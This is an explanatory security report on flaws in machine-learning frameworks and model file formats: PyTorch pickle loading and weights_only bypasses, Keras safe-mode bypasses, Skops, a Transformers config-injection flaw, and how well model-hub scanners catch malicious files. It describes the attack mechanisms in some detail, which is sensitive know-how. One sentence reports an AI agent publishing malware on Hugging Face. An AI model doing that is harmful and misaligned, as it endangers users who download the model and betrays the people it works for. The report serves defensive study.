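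Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) that they found this flaw with an automatic testing tool. TensorFlow's developers confirmed all six flaws the team reported but had fixed none when the paper appeared, whereas PyTorch's developers had fixed 53 of 98. Debian still offers an older TensorFlow, 2.14.1, in its development branches. Its *CVE-2025-55559* page lists that version as vulnerable but classes the issue as "unimportant".

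Several other operator CVEs from 2025 concern wrong results rather than crashes or stray writes. Yang and colleagues give two examples in PyTorch, CVE-2025-46148 and CVE-2025-46152, in which compiling a model changed its numerical output without warning. WatchStack's *tensorflow* page lists a similar TensorFlow entry, in which a compiled Embedding layer returned random values.

In 2026 Li and colleagues reported 13 new flaws in the operators of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Their paper gives no CVE numbers for them. Seven were invalid memory accesses, five of which produced no error message. Six of the 13 were in transposed convolutions. The team tested mostly common operators, a small part of the hundreds in each framework.

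### Which mistakes are most common

Two research teams have tried to count the causes of such flaws. Both searched the projects' histories for code changes with security-related words in their descriptions, then read the results and sorted them by hand.

| | Lai and colleagues | Shiri Harzevili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras, Caffe | TensorFlow, PyTorch, NumPy, pandas, SciPy, scikit-learn, mlpack |
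| Changes made up to | 10 January 2023 | 1 September 2021 |
| Flaws counted | 3,049 | 683 |
| of these in TensorFlow | 2,154 | 250 |
| of these in PyTorch | 217 | 75 |

Lai and colleagues combined official CVE entries with pull requests the projects had accepted. They first tuned their search terms by checking which known flaws in TensorFlow's published advisories the terms missed. Two of the researchers then independently labelled each flaw's cause, symptoms and fix, and they agreed on nearly all of the labels. They also decided whether each flaw was specific to deep learning, meaning it involved things such as tensors, models or GPUs.

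Among the flaws specific to deep learning, 68.95 per cent came from tensors whose properties the code had not validated, and 28.03 per cent came from unvalidated algorithm parameters, such as the batch size or the number of channels. Unvalidated parameters account for 9.65 per cent of all 3,049 flaws, which implies that roughly a third of the total were specific to deep learning. The others included memory leaks and buffer errors.

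The 97 per cent figure also depends on how the categories were defined. Lai and colleagues defined the flaws specific to deep learning largely by what the code had failed to validate, so validation failures unsurprisingly dominate. About 70 per cent of all the flaws were in TensorFlow, so the results describe that project much better than Keras or Caffe.

A more serious weakness is that nobody showed that most of these flaws were exploitable. The search terms included "crash", "fatal", "overflow" and "validation", which developers also use for errors unrelated to security. The listed causes include dead code, which can never run. Another example is a Keras layer that could divide by zero while normalizing its inputs, which would spoil a calculation but would not by itself allow an attack. Only 443 official CVEs went into the study. The total of 3,049 is therefore better read as a count of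 coding errors that might matter for security.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues presented their study at MSR 2023, a conference on mining software repositories. They found 5,609 candidate changes and kept 683 after reading the code and the discussions. Memory-management errors made up 33 per cent of the flaws, and numeric errors, mostly integer overflows, made up 28.9 per cent. Buffer overflows and other out-of-bounds buffer accesses accounted for only 14 per cent.

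They name unvalidated tensors and arrays as the most frequent root cause, but by their own count these caused 73 flaws, fewer than the 112 caused by poor memory management. Most of those 112 were in NumPy, SciPy and mlpack, where programmers often have to release memory by hand. In TensorFlow and PyTorch, though, missing validation was more common than any single kind of memory mistake, which agrees with Lai and colleagues.

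The repairs support the same conclusion. The largest group, 22.6 per cent, added checks, and half of those checks tested the properties of a tensor or array. This is fairly good evidence that missing validation is a leading cause of operator flaws in the two big frameworks. The totals are much less reliable. Lai and colleagues counted more than eight times as many flaws in TensorFlow as Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, and sixteen extra months of development can hardly explain the whole difference. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues also did not rate the flaws' severity, and many of the flaws were memory leaks, which merely make a program use more and more memory.

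### Who can supply the bad arguments

Anyone can crash TensorFlow on their own computer by passing invalid input to an operator, but this is a security problem only when the input comes from someone who should not be able to stop or control the program.

In the photograph service, the developer chose the stride, padding and grid size when building the model, and resizing fixes the tensor's shape. A user who uploads a picture therefore cannot set the stride to zero, request an impossible shape or send an empty tensor. Only the service's own programmer could trigger most of the flaws above, by mistake.

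The PNG decoder is an exception, because it processes the uploaded file itself. A service that decoded pictures with an affected version of TensorFlow exposed the flaw to every user, even though TensorFlow's developers consider PNG one of the formats that are safe to accept from untrusted users. The rating that Fluid Attacks lists is for a network attack by someone who already has limited privileges on the system, but a visitor uploading a picture to a public website would need no privileges.

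Other applications give users more control over the tensors. If a service accepts ready-made tensors, a user can send an empty tensor, or two tensors whose lengths do not match. If it analyses text or sound, the length of the user's input may determine the size of a tensor. Requiring a fixed shape does not always protect an application, because some operators use the values in one tensor as positions in another. UnsortedSegmentSum does this with its group numbers, so an application that takes those numbers from a user has to check them as well.

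Many advisories demonstrate a flaw through tf.raw_ops, an interface that lets a programmer call TensorFlow's operators directly. This proves that the operator lacks a check, but an application that uses the ordinary functions may never pass the arguments that trigger the flaw. To tell whether a particular service is in danger, someone reading the advisory also needs to trace where each argument comes from.

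Severity scores often don't show whether an attacker can choose an operator's arguments. OSV scores CVE-2025-55559 at 7.5, on the assumption that anyone on the network can carry out the attack without an account. Red Hat lowered the score to 6.5 because the attacker needs "the ability to run or modify TensorFlow model code". Ratings for the UnsortedSegmentSum flaw differ more. CIRCL's *GHSA-844w-j86r-4x2j* (2019) rates its severity as low, while OSV's *CVE-2019-16778* (2019) lists 9.8 out of 10, on the same assumption as OSV's other score. The lower ratings seem more accurate for a typical application, where a stranger cannot choose the arguments.

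A model file gives an attacker the most control over operators, because whoever writes it can choose which operators run and with which parameters, including values no sensible developer would use. An attacker could exploit the TensorFlow Lite flaw with just a crafted model. On a platform that runs models from many customers, one such file could interrupt the service for all of them, and a memory error might help the attacker escape the sandbox. On a developer's computer, the attacker may not need an operator flaw, since some formats let the file run code as soon as the developer loads it.

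## PyTorch model files and the pickle format

A PyTorch model file is usually a ZIP archive. It stores the model's learned numbers as raw bytes, along with instructions in Python's pickle format for turning those bytes back into tensors. These instructions are in effect a small program, which runs when someone loads the file.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle can store almost any Python object, including instances of user-defined classes, because it saves instructions for building the object. The loader carries these out one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the end. Most instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or combine items into a list or dictionary, but GLOBAL imports a function or class by name, and REDUCE calls it.

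The file below uses both to count the letters in the word "tensor". It calls len, Python's function for measuring length.

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the name len | Imports the function | len |
| Text, "tensor" | Adds the text | len, "tensor" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the last item as a set of arguments | len, ("tensor") |
| REDUCE | Calls the function with these arguments | 6 |
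| STOP | Returns the last item | empty |

The program that opened the file receives the number 6. This file is valid and len is harmless, but the file's author chooses the name that follows GLOBAL, and ordinary pickle accepts any function Python can import, including those that run system commands or delete files. The call happens during loading, so rejecting the result afterward is too late to prevent it.

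PyTorch cannot forbid all such calls, because it rebuilds each tensor by calling one of its own functions. Other Python formats have the same weakness, and *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists joblib, dill and cloudpickle among them. People use all three to save models from scikit-learn, a popular package for simpler kinds of machine learning.

Malicious code in model files can also come from insiders. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki mentions an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who attacked training on a large cluster partly by inserting malicious code into checkpoints. A rule against downloading models from unknown people would not have prevented this.

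### The weights_only setting

PyTorch's developers responded with weights_only, an option of the loading function torch.load. When it is on, PyTorch uses its own restricted loader instead of Python's. This loader supports only some of pickle's instructions and stops with an error at any other. When it reaches GLOBAL, it looks up the name in a list of permitted functions and classes without importing anything, and stops if the name is missing. It would reject the example above at the first line, because len is not on the list.

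PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* lists the types that the first version permitted, which were basic Python types, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with tensors and a few related PyTorch classes. An older copy of the loader's source code, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, shows further checks. REDUCE looks up the function again before calling it. BUILD, an instruction that fills in an object's internal data, works by default only on tensors, model parameters and one kind of dictionary.

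The option was off by default at first, so an ordinary call to torch.load still ran any code the file contained. PyTorch began warning that the default would change in version 2.4 and turned the option on by default in version 2.6.

The restricted loader can load a model's learned parameters but not the whole model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) explains that the user has to get the model's Python code separately, create an empty model with it and then load the parameters. A file that contains a complete model object now fails to load. Files with NumPy arrays or specialised kinds of tensor also fail unless the user adds the necessary classes to the allowlist.

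Each class a user approves weakens the protection somewhat, because the loader then runs that class's own code for creating and restoring objects, with data from the file. The user has to judge whether this code is safe with hostile data, which is hard to tell from a class name in an error message. The message also includes the command that approves the class, so a hurried user can approve it without investigating. For complete models, mikaylagawarecki advises turning `weights_only` off, which restores the old behaviour and all its risks.

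PyTorch's developers describe the restricted loader as "secure to our knowledge" in their security policy, but they add that it has a much larger attack surface than Safetensors.

### A bypass in 2025

In April 2025, security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a model file could run commands even with `weights_only` turned on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected PyTorch up to version 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed it and also enabled `weights_only` by default.

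The advisory, which OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) reproduces, does not identify the check that failed. Zhou's main point in it is that the flaw exposed people who had followed the official advice. PyTorch's documentation had described loading with weights_only as safe, so users who knew about the danger of pickle had turned it on.

OSV lists a severity of 9.3, on the assumption that the victim doesn't have to do anything. That assumption holds for an automated service that loads models as customers upload them, but not for a researcher who loads a downloaded model.

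In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a forum discussion, a user who could not move off version 2.1.2 described copying ten code changes from version 2.6 into it, after which the loader's tests produced a series of errors. A respondent said that adapting the fix to such an old version made little sense, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should do in general. This advice is sound for a company that trains its own models, but less helpful for people who use models from public collections.

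### Memory corruption without a forbidden call

In January 2026 PyTorch's developers disclosed another flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747, also found by Zhou. An attacker could exploit it with a file that called no function outside the permitted list. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes.

The first flaw was in SETITEM, the instruction that adds an entry to a dictionary. The loader takes a key and a value from the stack and stores the value under that key in the object beneath them. This is safe if the object is a dictionary, but Python uses the same operation to write to other kinds of object, and on a tensor it changes the number at a given position in memory. In the older source code, the loader checks that an object is a list before adding an item to it, but has no matching check for dictionaries. A file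 could therefore apply SETITEM to objects other than dictionaries, including tensors.

The second cause was that the loader did not properly check the declared size of a block of raw data against its actual size. The file declares how many numbers the block contains, but the block itself is stored elsewhere in the archive. If a file declared 1,000,000 four-byte numbers but supplied only 100, PyTorch would treat the data as 4,000,000 bytes long when only 400 bytes existed. Any operator that used the 101st number could then read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else.

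The two errors may also have made each other worse. PyTorch normally blocks writes past the end of a tensor, but the check relies on the tensor's recorded size. If that size is false, SETITEM might pass the check and still write outside the real data. The advisory lists the errors separately and does not describe this combination.

According to OSV, the result was corrupted memory and "potentially" arbitrary code execution. Code execution is less certain here than with ordinary pickle, where an attacker only has to name a function, because turning a stray write into control of the program usually requires knowing what is nearby in memory. The flaw still received a severity score of 8.8.

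The list of permitted functions worked as intended here, and a shorter list would not have helped. Such a list limits what a file can call, but the loader must still process every instruction and size the attacker writes, so its code needs the same type and size checks as an image decoder or a numerical operator. PyTorch's developers fixed both errors in version 2.10.0.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) classifies the vulnerability as deserialization of untrusted data and code injection, but not as a memory error. A count of memory-safety flaws by category would therefore miss it.

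Three days after the flaw was disclosed, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks that used it, according to GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). However, old versions remain in use. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, from two of its releases, as vulnerable. Version 2.6.0 has the fix for the 2025 bypass but not for the memory errors.

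### The Hugging Face flaw of June 2026

Many developers never call torch.load themselves. They use Transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face, whose website hosts the largest public collection of models. With one line of code, the library downloads a model from the site, loads it and prepares it for use.

Some models need Python code that is not part of the Transformers library. Transformers may download and run such code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default. Attackers try to exploit users who turn it on. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found in November 2026 that an AI agent had published a fake language model whose configuration led to password-stealing code. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories on the same day, and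 JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim.

The flaw made public in June 2026 let a model run code even when the setting was off. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* traces it to config.json, a text file that describes a model's structure. JSON can hold text, numbers and lists but has no instruction for calling a function, so the danger came from what Transformers did with the text.

When Transformers read the file, it copied nearly every field into its own configuration object, including internal fields that only the library's programmers should have set. One of these fields selects the code for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Transformers can download fast versions of this code from Hugging Face's site. If the field contained the name of a repository there, the library downloaded and ran a Python package from that repository without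 checking trust_remote_code.

The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, describes two safeguards in its report *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*. Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration and replaced a similar public field when it loaded one. Neither step removed the internal field from a file that an attacker had written by hand.

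The NVD entry lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional kernels package installed. Pluto Security's account is more convincing because it identifies the version that introduced the faulty code and the package that performed the download.

The same condition reduces the number of people affected. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The kernels figure is the better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached, although the company argues, perhaps correctly, that kernels is most common on GPU servers, which hold the most valuable data. Both figures count downloads, and one automated system can produce thousands of them.

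Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026. The CVE entry followed on 24 May, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported the full disclosure on 4 June. For almost three months, users could install the fix but had little reason to hurry. Near the end of that period, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads. GCVE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists a severity of 7.8 and shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation by 26 May.

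Similar flaws soon followed. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes how one part of Transformers let an untrusted model's own configuration override trust_remote_code. In July, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three more flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. In September, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) described a milder flaw, in which Transformers saved a stranger's code on the user's computer before asking permission but did not run it without consent.

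None of these flaws depends on pickle, so a developer who stored the model's weights in a safer format could still have loaded a malicious configuration with them.

### How common malicious model files are

To find malicious models, Zhao and colleagues used a system that extracts code from model files and traces what it would do. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face's collection kept at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Some opened a remote shell on the victim's machine, and others stole passwords saved in the browser. The team also found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets.

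The results of a much larger scan seem far worse. By 1 April 2025, the security company Protect AI had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models (*4M Models Scanned*, 2025). If each repository holds one model, about one model in 27 was flagged.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the two teams counted. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI flagged 3,354 because they used functions that can run arbitrary code. A flagged file contains something an attacker could use, but the code may be harmless and its author may not have intended any harm. One model can also produce many issues, and in the 2025 scan the average was nearly seven.

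In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested several scanners on 252 harmless model files. Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, wrongly flagged 16 of them for using getattr, a Python function that ordinary models often need. Another scanner, ModelAudit, wrongly flagged 91, in some cases because it mistook ordinary dictionaries of learned numbers for attempts to exploit CVE-2026-24747. Every such dictionary needs an instruction like SETITEM, so the instruction alone is weak evidence of an attack.

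Even a file that runs unexpected code may be only a test. Of the 84 files labelled malicious in the same collection, 16 only printed text. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that JFrog flagged about 100 suspicious models on Hugging Face, 95 per cent of them for PyTorch, but acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them.

A clean scan does not prove that a file is safe. Ali and Case ran 145,000 models from three websites and recorded what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks, detected 56 per cent of these, and ModelScan detected 29 per cent. The comparison favours the team's own system, because the 41 exclude any malicious model it missed. The team describes only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of them opened a remote shell, went undetected for three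 days and had been downloaded 108 times when the team found it.

Results also depend on the formats and tricks that a scan covers. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported in November 2026 that only five were malicious. All five used GGUF, a format without pickle instructions. It seems unlikely that these were the only malicious models on the site, since Ali and Case had found 41 among six weeks of uploads, though Hugging Face may have removed many of those by then.

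The number of malicious files is a poor measure of the harm, because one popular file can reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones. Pluto Security cites a fake privacy tool that reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models and got about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The tool stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, but only from people who ran a script that came with it.

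## Model formats presented as safe: Keras, Skops and TensorFlow

A pickle file can specify which functions the loader calls, so several projects have designed model formats that avoid pickle. Some describe the model's structure in JSON, and others store it as a graph, which lists operators and the connections between them. Neither kind of file needs to contain Python code, but this does not guarantee that loading one is safe.

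That conclusion overlooks what the loader does with the file. A Keras model file, whose name ends in .keras, is a ZIP archive built around a JSON file called config.json. For the photograph service, config.json would list the model's layers. The entry for a convolution would name the class, Conv2D, and the Python module that contains it, and give settings such as the grid size and stride. To rebuild the model, Keras imports the module, looks up the class and calls it with those settings, much as pickle's loader does when it carries out GLOBAL and REDUCE. Although config.json contains only data, its author chooses which code the loader runs by naming it there.

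The danger therefore depends on which names the loader accepts. An attacker can do little if it accepts only a few dozen layer types, but can use almost everything in Python if it accepts any name in any installed module. Developers have good reasons to accept many names, since researchers constantly invent new layers and want to save them. Digregorio and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, argue that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whether the file contains JSON or pickle.

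### Five frameworks compared

The Milan team compared how five widely used frameworks save models, based on the frameworks' official documentation. One of them, XGBoost, builds models from decision trees rather than neural networks.

| Framework | Format or setting | Complete model in one package? | Protection against hostile files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | .keras, safe mode on | Yes | Refuses Python code stored in the file |
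| Keras | .keras, safe mode off | Yes | None |
| Keras | Weights only | No | No model code in the file |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Yes | None |
| TensorFlow | Training checkpoint | No | No model code in the file |
| PyTorch | weights_only off | Yes, unless it uses custom classes | None |
| PyTorch | weights_only on | No | Restricted loader |
| scikit-learn | pickle, joblib or cloudpickle | Yes | None |
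| scikit-learn | Skops | Yes | User must approve unfamiliar types |
| scikit-learn | ONNX | Yes | Limited set of operators |
| XGBoost | JSON | Yes, except some training settings | No code in the file |
| XGBoost | pickle | Yes | None |

Most of the protected formats are safer because they leave something out. A weights-only file lacks the model's code, and getting that code from a stranger brings the danger back. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, limits models to predefined operators. The scikit-learn documentation calls it the most secure option, but many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it, and it suits running a model better than training one. XGBoost can store its models as plain JSON because they all share a structure already defined in the library. The JSON files leave out training settings, however, and the XGBoost documentation recommends pickle to people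 who need them.

Of these options, only Keras with safe mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, offered a complete, flexible model and also advertised protection. Digregorio and colleagues examined the code of both by hand and found three previously unknown flaws in each. All six let a model file run arbitrary code on the computer that loaded it.

### Attacks on Keras's safe mode

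Keras introduced safe mode in version 2.13 because earlier versions ran the Python code in a Lambda layer without the user's approval. Safe mode is on by default and blocks such code from loading.

Attackers could exploit the first of the Keras flaws, CVE-2025-1550, without storing code in the model. Config.json could name any function in any Python module as if it were a layer, and Keras checked only that the name belonged to a function. The researchers named the Python function that starts other programs, and Keras ran their command while loading the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) lists a severity of 7.3 under CVSS version 4 and 9.8 under version 3.

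Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by restricting imports to an allowlist of a few trusted packages, mainly Keras's own. INCIBE lists only versions before 3.8.0 as vulnerable, but the Milan team, which reported the flaw, says 3.9 was the first fixed version. It is safer to assume that 3.8 is vulnerable.

The allowlist had a gap, because Keras's own packages contain many functions that nobody intended as layers. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of storing code, and safe mode checked only for stored code. A model file could therefore call Keras's download function and save a file from the internet wherever the attacker wanted. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) gives the example of replacing the list of keys that a computer accepts for remote login, which would let the attacker log in. Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog and the Milan team independently reported this flaw,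 CVE-2025-8747.

The Milan team also found a more direct route, CVE-2025-9906. One of the permitted packages contained a Keras function that switches safe mode off. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9906 Detail*, a single file could call this function and then supply a Lambda layer with any Python code. Safe mode was therefore off by the time Keras reached the harmful layer, even though the user had loaded the file with it on.

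Keras 3.11.0 fixed both flaws. It accepts an object from a permitted module only if Keras designed the object's type for saving, and it blocks several internal functions by name. According to GCVE's *GHSA-36fq-jgmw-4r9c* (2025), the release also applies safe mode before reading the configuration, so the file can no longer change the setting.

The last of the three flaws, CVE-2025-9905, was in how Keras loads HDF5, an older format it still supports, whose file names end in .h5 or .hdf5. The loading function accepted the safe mode setting for these files but never passed it to the code that read them. To exploit the flaw, an attacker only had to save a model with a malicious Lambda layer in the old format.

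The documentation said that safe mode applied only to the newer format, but Keras gave no warning when someone used the setting with a file in the older format. In the report reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the finder says they asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

### Google and the Keras team disagree

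The Milan team first reported the HDF5 flaw to Google's open-source security team. Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, meaning a protection that developers promise attackers cannot bypass. It had changed its view after the report on reusing Keras's own functions. It argued that a truly safe mode is not possible in Python, because "models are code" and loading a stranger's model is like running a stranger's program.

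Google's staff added that they did not speak for the Keras developers, who might see the matter differently. When the researchers contacted the developers through GitHub, they accepted the report and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. The finder had suggested that Keras should stop with an error if someone used safe mode with an old file. The developers instead made safe mode work for old files, including the restrictions they had added after the earlier attacks. Google then issued the CVE number for the flaw, although its panel had declined to fix it.

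The history of safe mode supports Google's general point, since each of the first two repairs left attackers another way in. But the Keras team was still right to fix the flaw, because the repair stopped an attack that any beginner could carry out, and because a user who sets an option called safe_mode to True is asking for protection.

### Keras flaws since then

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one Keras advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026, not counting duplicates. The increase does not necessarily mean the code got worse. The .keras format had no CVE before CVE-2025-1550, probably because few people had examined it. The developers also fixed at least one problem without publishing an advisory. In January 2025 they stopped Keras from loading pickle data in a rarely used type of weights file, almost a year after someone reported the weakness through a bug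 bounty platform.

Several of the newer flaws again allowed code execution. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-368* (2026) describes one in Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, where a file containing TorchModuleWrapper, a layer that wraps a PyTorch model, could run code despite safe mode. The security company HiddenLayer reported this flaw, CVE-2025-49655, on 30 July 2025, according to the timeline in its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025). Keras published a fix on 13 August, but HiddenLayer did not disclose the flaw until 17 October, after the developers had stopped answering its messages about a joint announcement.

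In July 2026 two more flaws showed that safe mode could fail when nobody had set it. Safe mode can be on, off or None (unset). The ordinary loading function turns it on, but it is None when a program rebuilds a single layer directly. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026), the Lambda layer treated None as off and loaded the stored code (CVE-2026-12481). The PyTorch wrapper had a similar flaw and loaded pickle data without PyTorch's weights_only protection (CVE-2026-12484).

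OSV lists Keras 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as the fixed versions for both flaws. But the description in its entry for the wrapper flaw, *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026), lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable, so users cannot tell from the entry whether that version is safe.

Other flaws let an attacker use a model file to read data they should not have access to. Safe mode controls how Keras rebuilds objects but not how it reads weights, according to the advisory for CVE-2026-1669 on VersionEye's *Python/keras/3.13.1* page. Keras stores weights in HDF5 files, which can link to other files. An attacker could use such a link to make Keras copy a file from the victim's computer into the model's tensors. To recover the contents, the attacker would also need to query the model or obtain a newly saved copy of it. That is unlikely on a researcher's laptop but quite possible on a service that runs customers' models.

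NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* describes a fix that blocks HDF5 external links, but the fix was incomplete. GitLab lists a later flaw that used virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature that reads from outside files, and then another in two functions that skipped the new checks. A layer that turns words into numbers had a related weakness, CVE-2025-12058. The layer could load its vocabulary from any local file or web address until Keras 3.12.0 fixed this, according to Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting keras package, versions [,3.12.0)* (2025).

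A small file can also exhaust a computer's memory. GitLab's example is a file of 100 to 400 kilobytes that declares a tensor of 50,000,000 × 50,000,000 numbers, which would need ten million gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keras 3.12.1 added a size check to its tool for editing model files, but the ordinary loader had the same weakness, which Rapid7 lists separately as CVE-2026-12570. In Keras 3.14.0, crafted layer names could make the library write outside its working directory, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-12479 Detail*.

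None of these fixes helps people who do not update. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads in the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out in March 2025. The new version was the most downloaded, followed by two versions from 2023: 2.15.0, with 1.1 million downloads, and 2.13.1, with 900,000. Many of these downloads probably came from automated systems.

### Skops

Like Keras, Skops describes models in JSON, but it involves the user more. Before loading a file, the user can list the types in it that Skops does not already trust, and loading fails unless the user approves them. This protection works only if the listed names match what Skops will run, and in two of the flaws they did not.

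In CVE-2025-54413, Skops checked the class that a file declared for an object but not which of the object's attributes the file then used. An attacker could start from a harmless object and follow a chain of attributes to Python's functions for running code. The user might see only int, Python's type for whole numbers, on the list to approve. In CVE-2025-54412, Skops showed the user a combined module and function name to approve, then looked up the function in a different module. A name that seemed to belong to scikit-learn could therefore lead to a function that calls any other function.

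Skops 0.12.0 fixed both flaws by requiring the declared names to match the real ones and including the attributes in the list the user sees. What Skops checks now matches what it runs, but users still have to judge unfamiliar names, as they do with PyTorch's allowlist.

The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-54886, was in the part of Skops that writes a description page for a model. If the model file was not a valid ZIP archive, Skops loaded it with joblib, which uses pickle. An attacker could give a pickle file the extension .skops, and the user would have no sign that the checks had been skipped. Since version 0.13.0, Skops uses joblib there only if the user explicitly allows it.

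### What scanners and users noticed

Websites that distribute models could add protection by checking the files. Of the five hubs the Milan team compared, only Hugging Face documents such checks. TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and Kaggle Models document no scanning, although Kaggle's online notebooks run in isolation from the user's computer. PyTorch Hub downloads a project from GitHub and runs its Python code.

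With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their attacks to see whether its four scanners would detect them. They did not disguise the files, and the flaws had been public for several weeks. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious one or none. Hugging Face labels each file according to the most severe result from any scanner.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
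|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: any function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras: reuse of Keras's own functions | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras: malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops: unchecked attributes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops: wrong module | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops: pickle file named .skops | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
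| Malicious Lambda layer, .keras | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, either format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, either format | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The other two scanners, ClamAV and Picklescan, flagged nothing. This is unsurprising for ClamAV, which looks for ordinary malware. Picklescan should have detected the malicious pickle file, but it relied on the file's name. It flagged the file when the team renamed it to end in .pkl or .pt.

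Protect AI correctly flagged the reuse of Keras's functions as suspicious, but only because the file had a Lambda layer, and it gave the same warning for a harmless Lambda layer. The "Safe" labels on the two Skops attacks are worse, because no scanner on the site supported the format and the site should have labelled the files "not checked".

To find out how much people trust such assurances, the team surveyed 62 practitioners without telling them the survey was about security. The team analysed answers from the 53 who had loaded or shared models before, nine of whom specialised in cybersecurity. Respondents saw short programs that loaded a model and rated how comfortable they would feel running them on a scale from 1 to 10.

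| | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.0054 for PyTorch), but the increase for Keras was much larger. This may be partly because the setting name "safe mode" sounds safer than "weights only". Respondents may also have disliked having to get the PyTorch model's code separately. Of the 53 respondents, 39 said that a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable.

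Some of this confidence is reasonable, because safe mode does stop the simplest attack. But four of the nine security specialists still worried about code execution with safe mode on, compared with four of the other 44 respondents. That difference is hard to dismiss, although the survey was small and the team recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

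### TensorFlow models without a bug

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a directory containing its learned parameters and a file that describes a graph, which specifies the operators to run and the data to run them on. TensorFlow can therefore run the model without the Python code that created it. The file cannot specify an arbitrary Python function as a layer, which Keras files once allowed. But some TensorFlow operators do more than arithmetic. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* names ReadFile and WriteFile, which read and write files on the computer that runs the model.

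These operators have legitimate uses, such as reading a text model's vocabulary from a file. An attacker can use the same operators to read a password file or overwrite a program's settings. TensorFlow is working as designed in these attacks, which don't depend on a missing check or memory corruption.

In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how far an attacker could misuse the functions in a saved TensorFlow model, a method they named TensorAbuse. They first identified 1,083 persistent functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0, meaning functions that remain part of a model after someone saves it. They then used large language models to work out what each function could do besides its obvious purpose, such as reading files or sending messages over a network.

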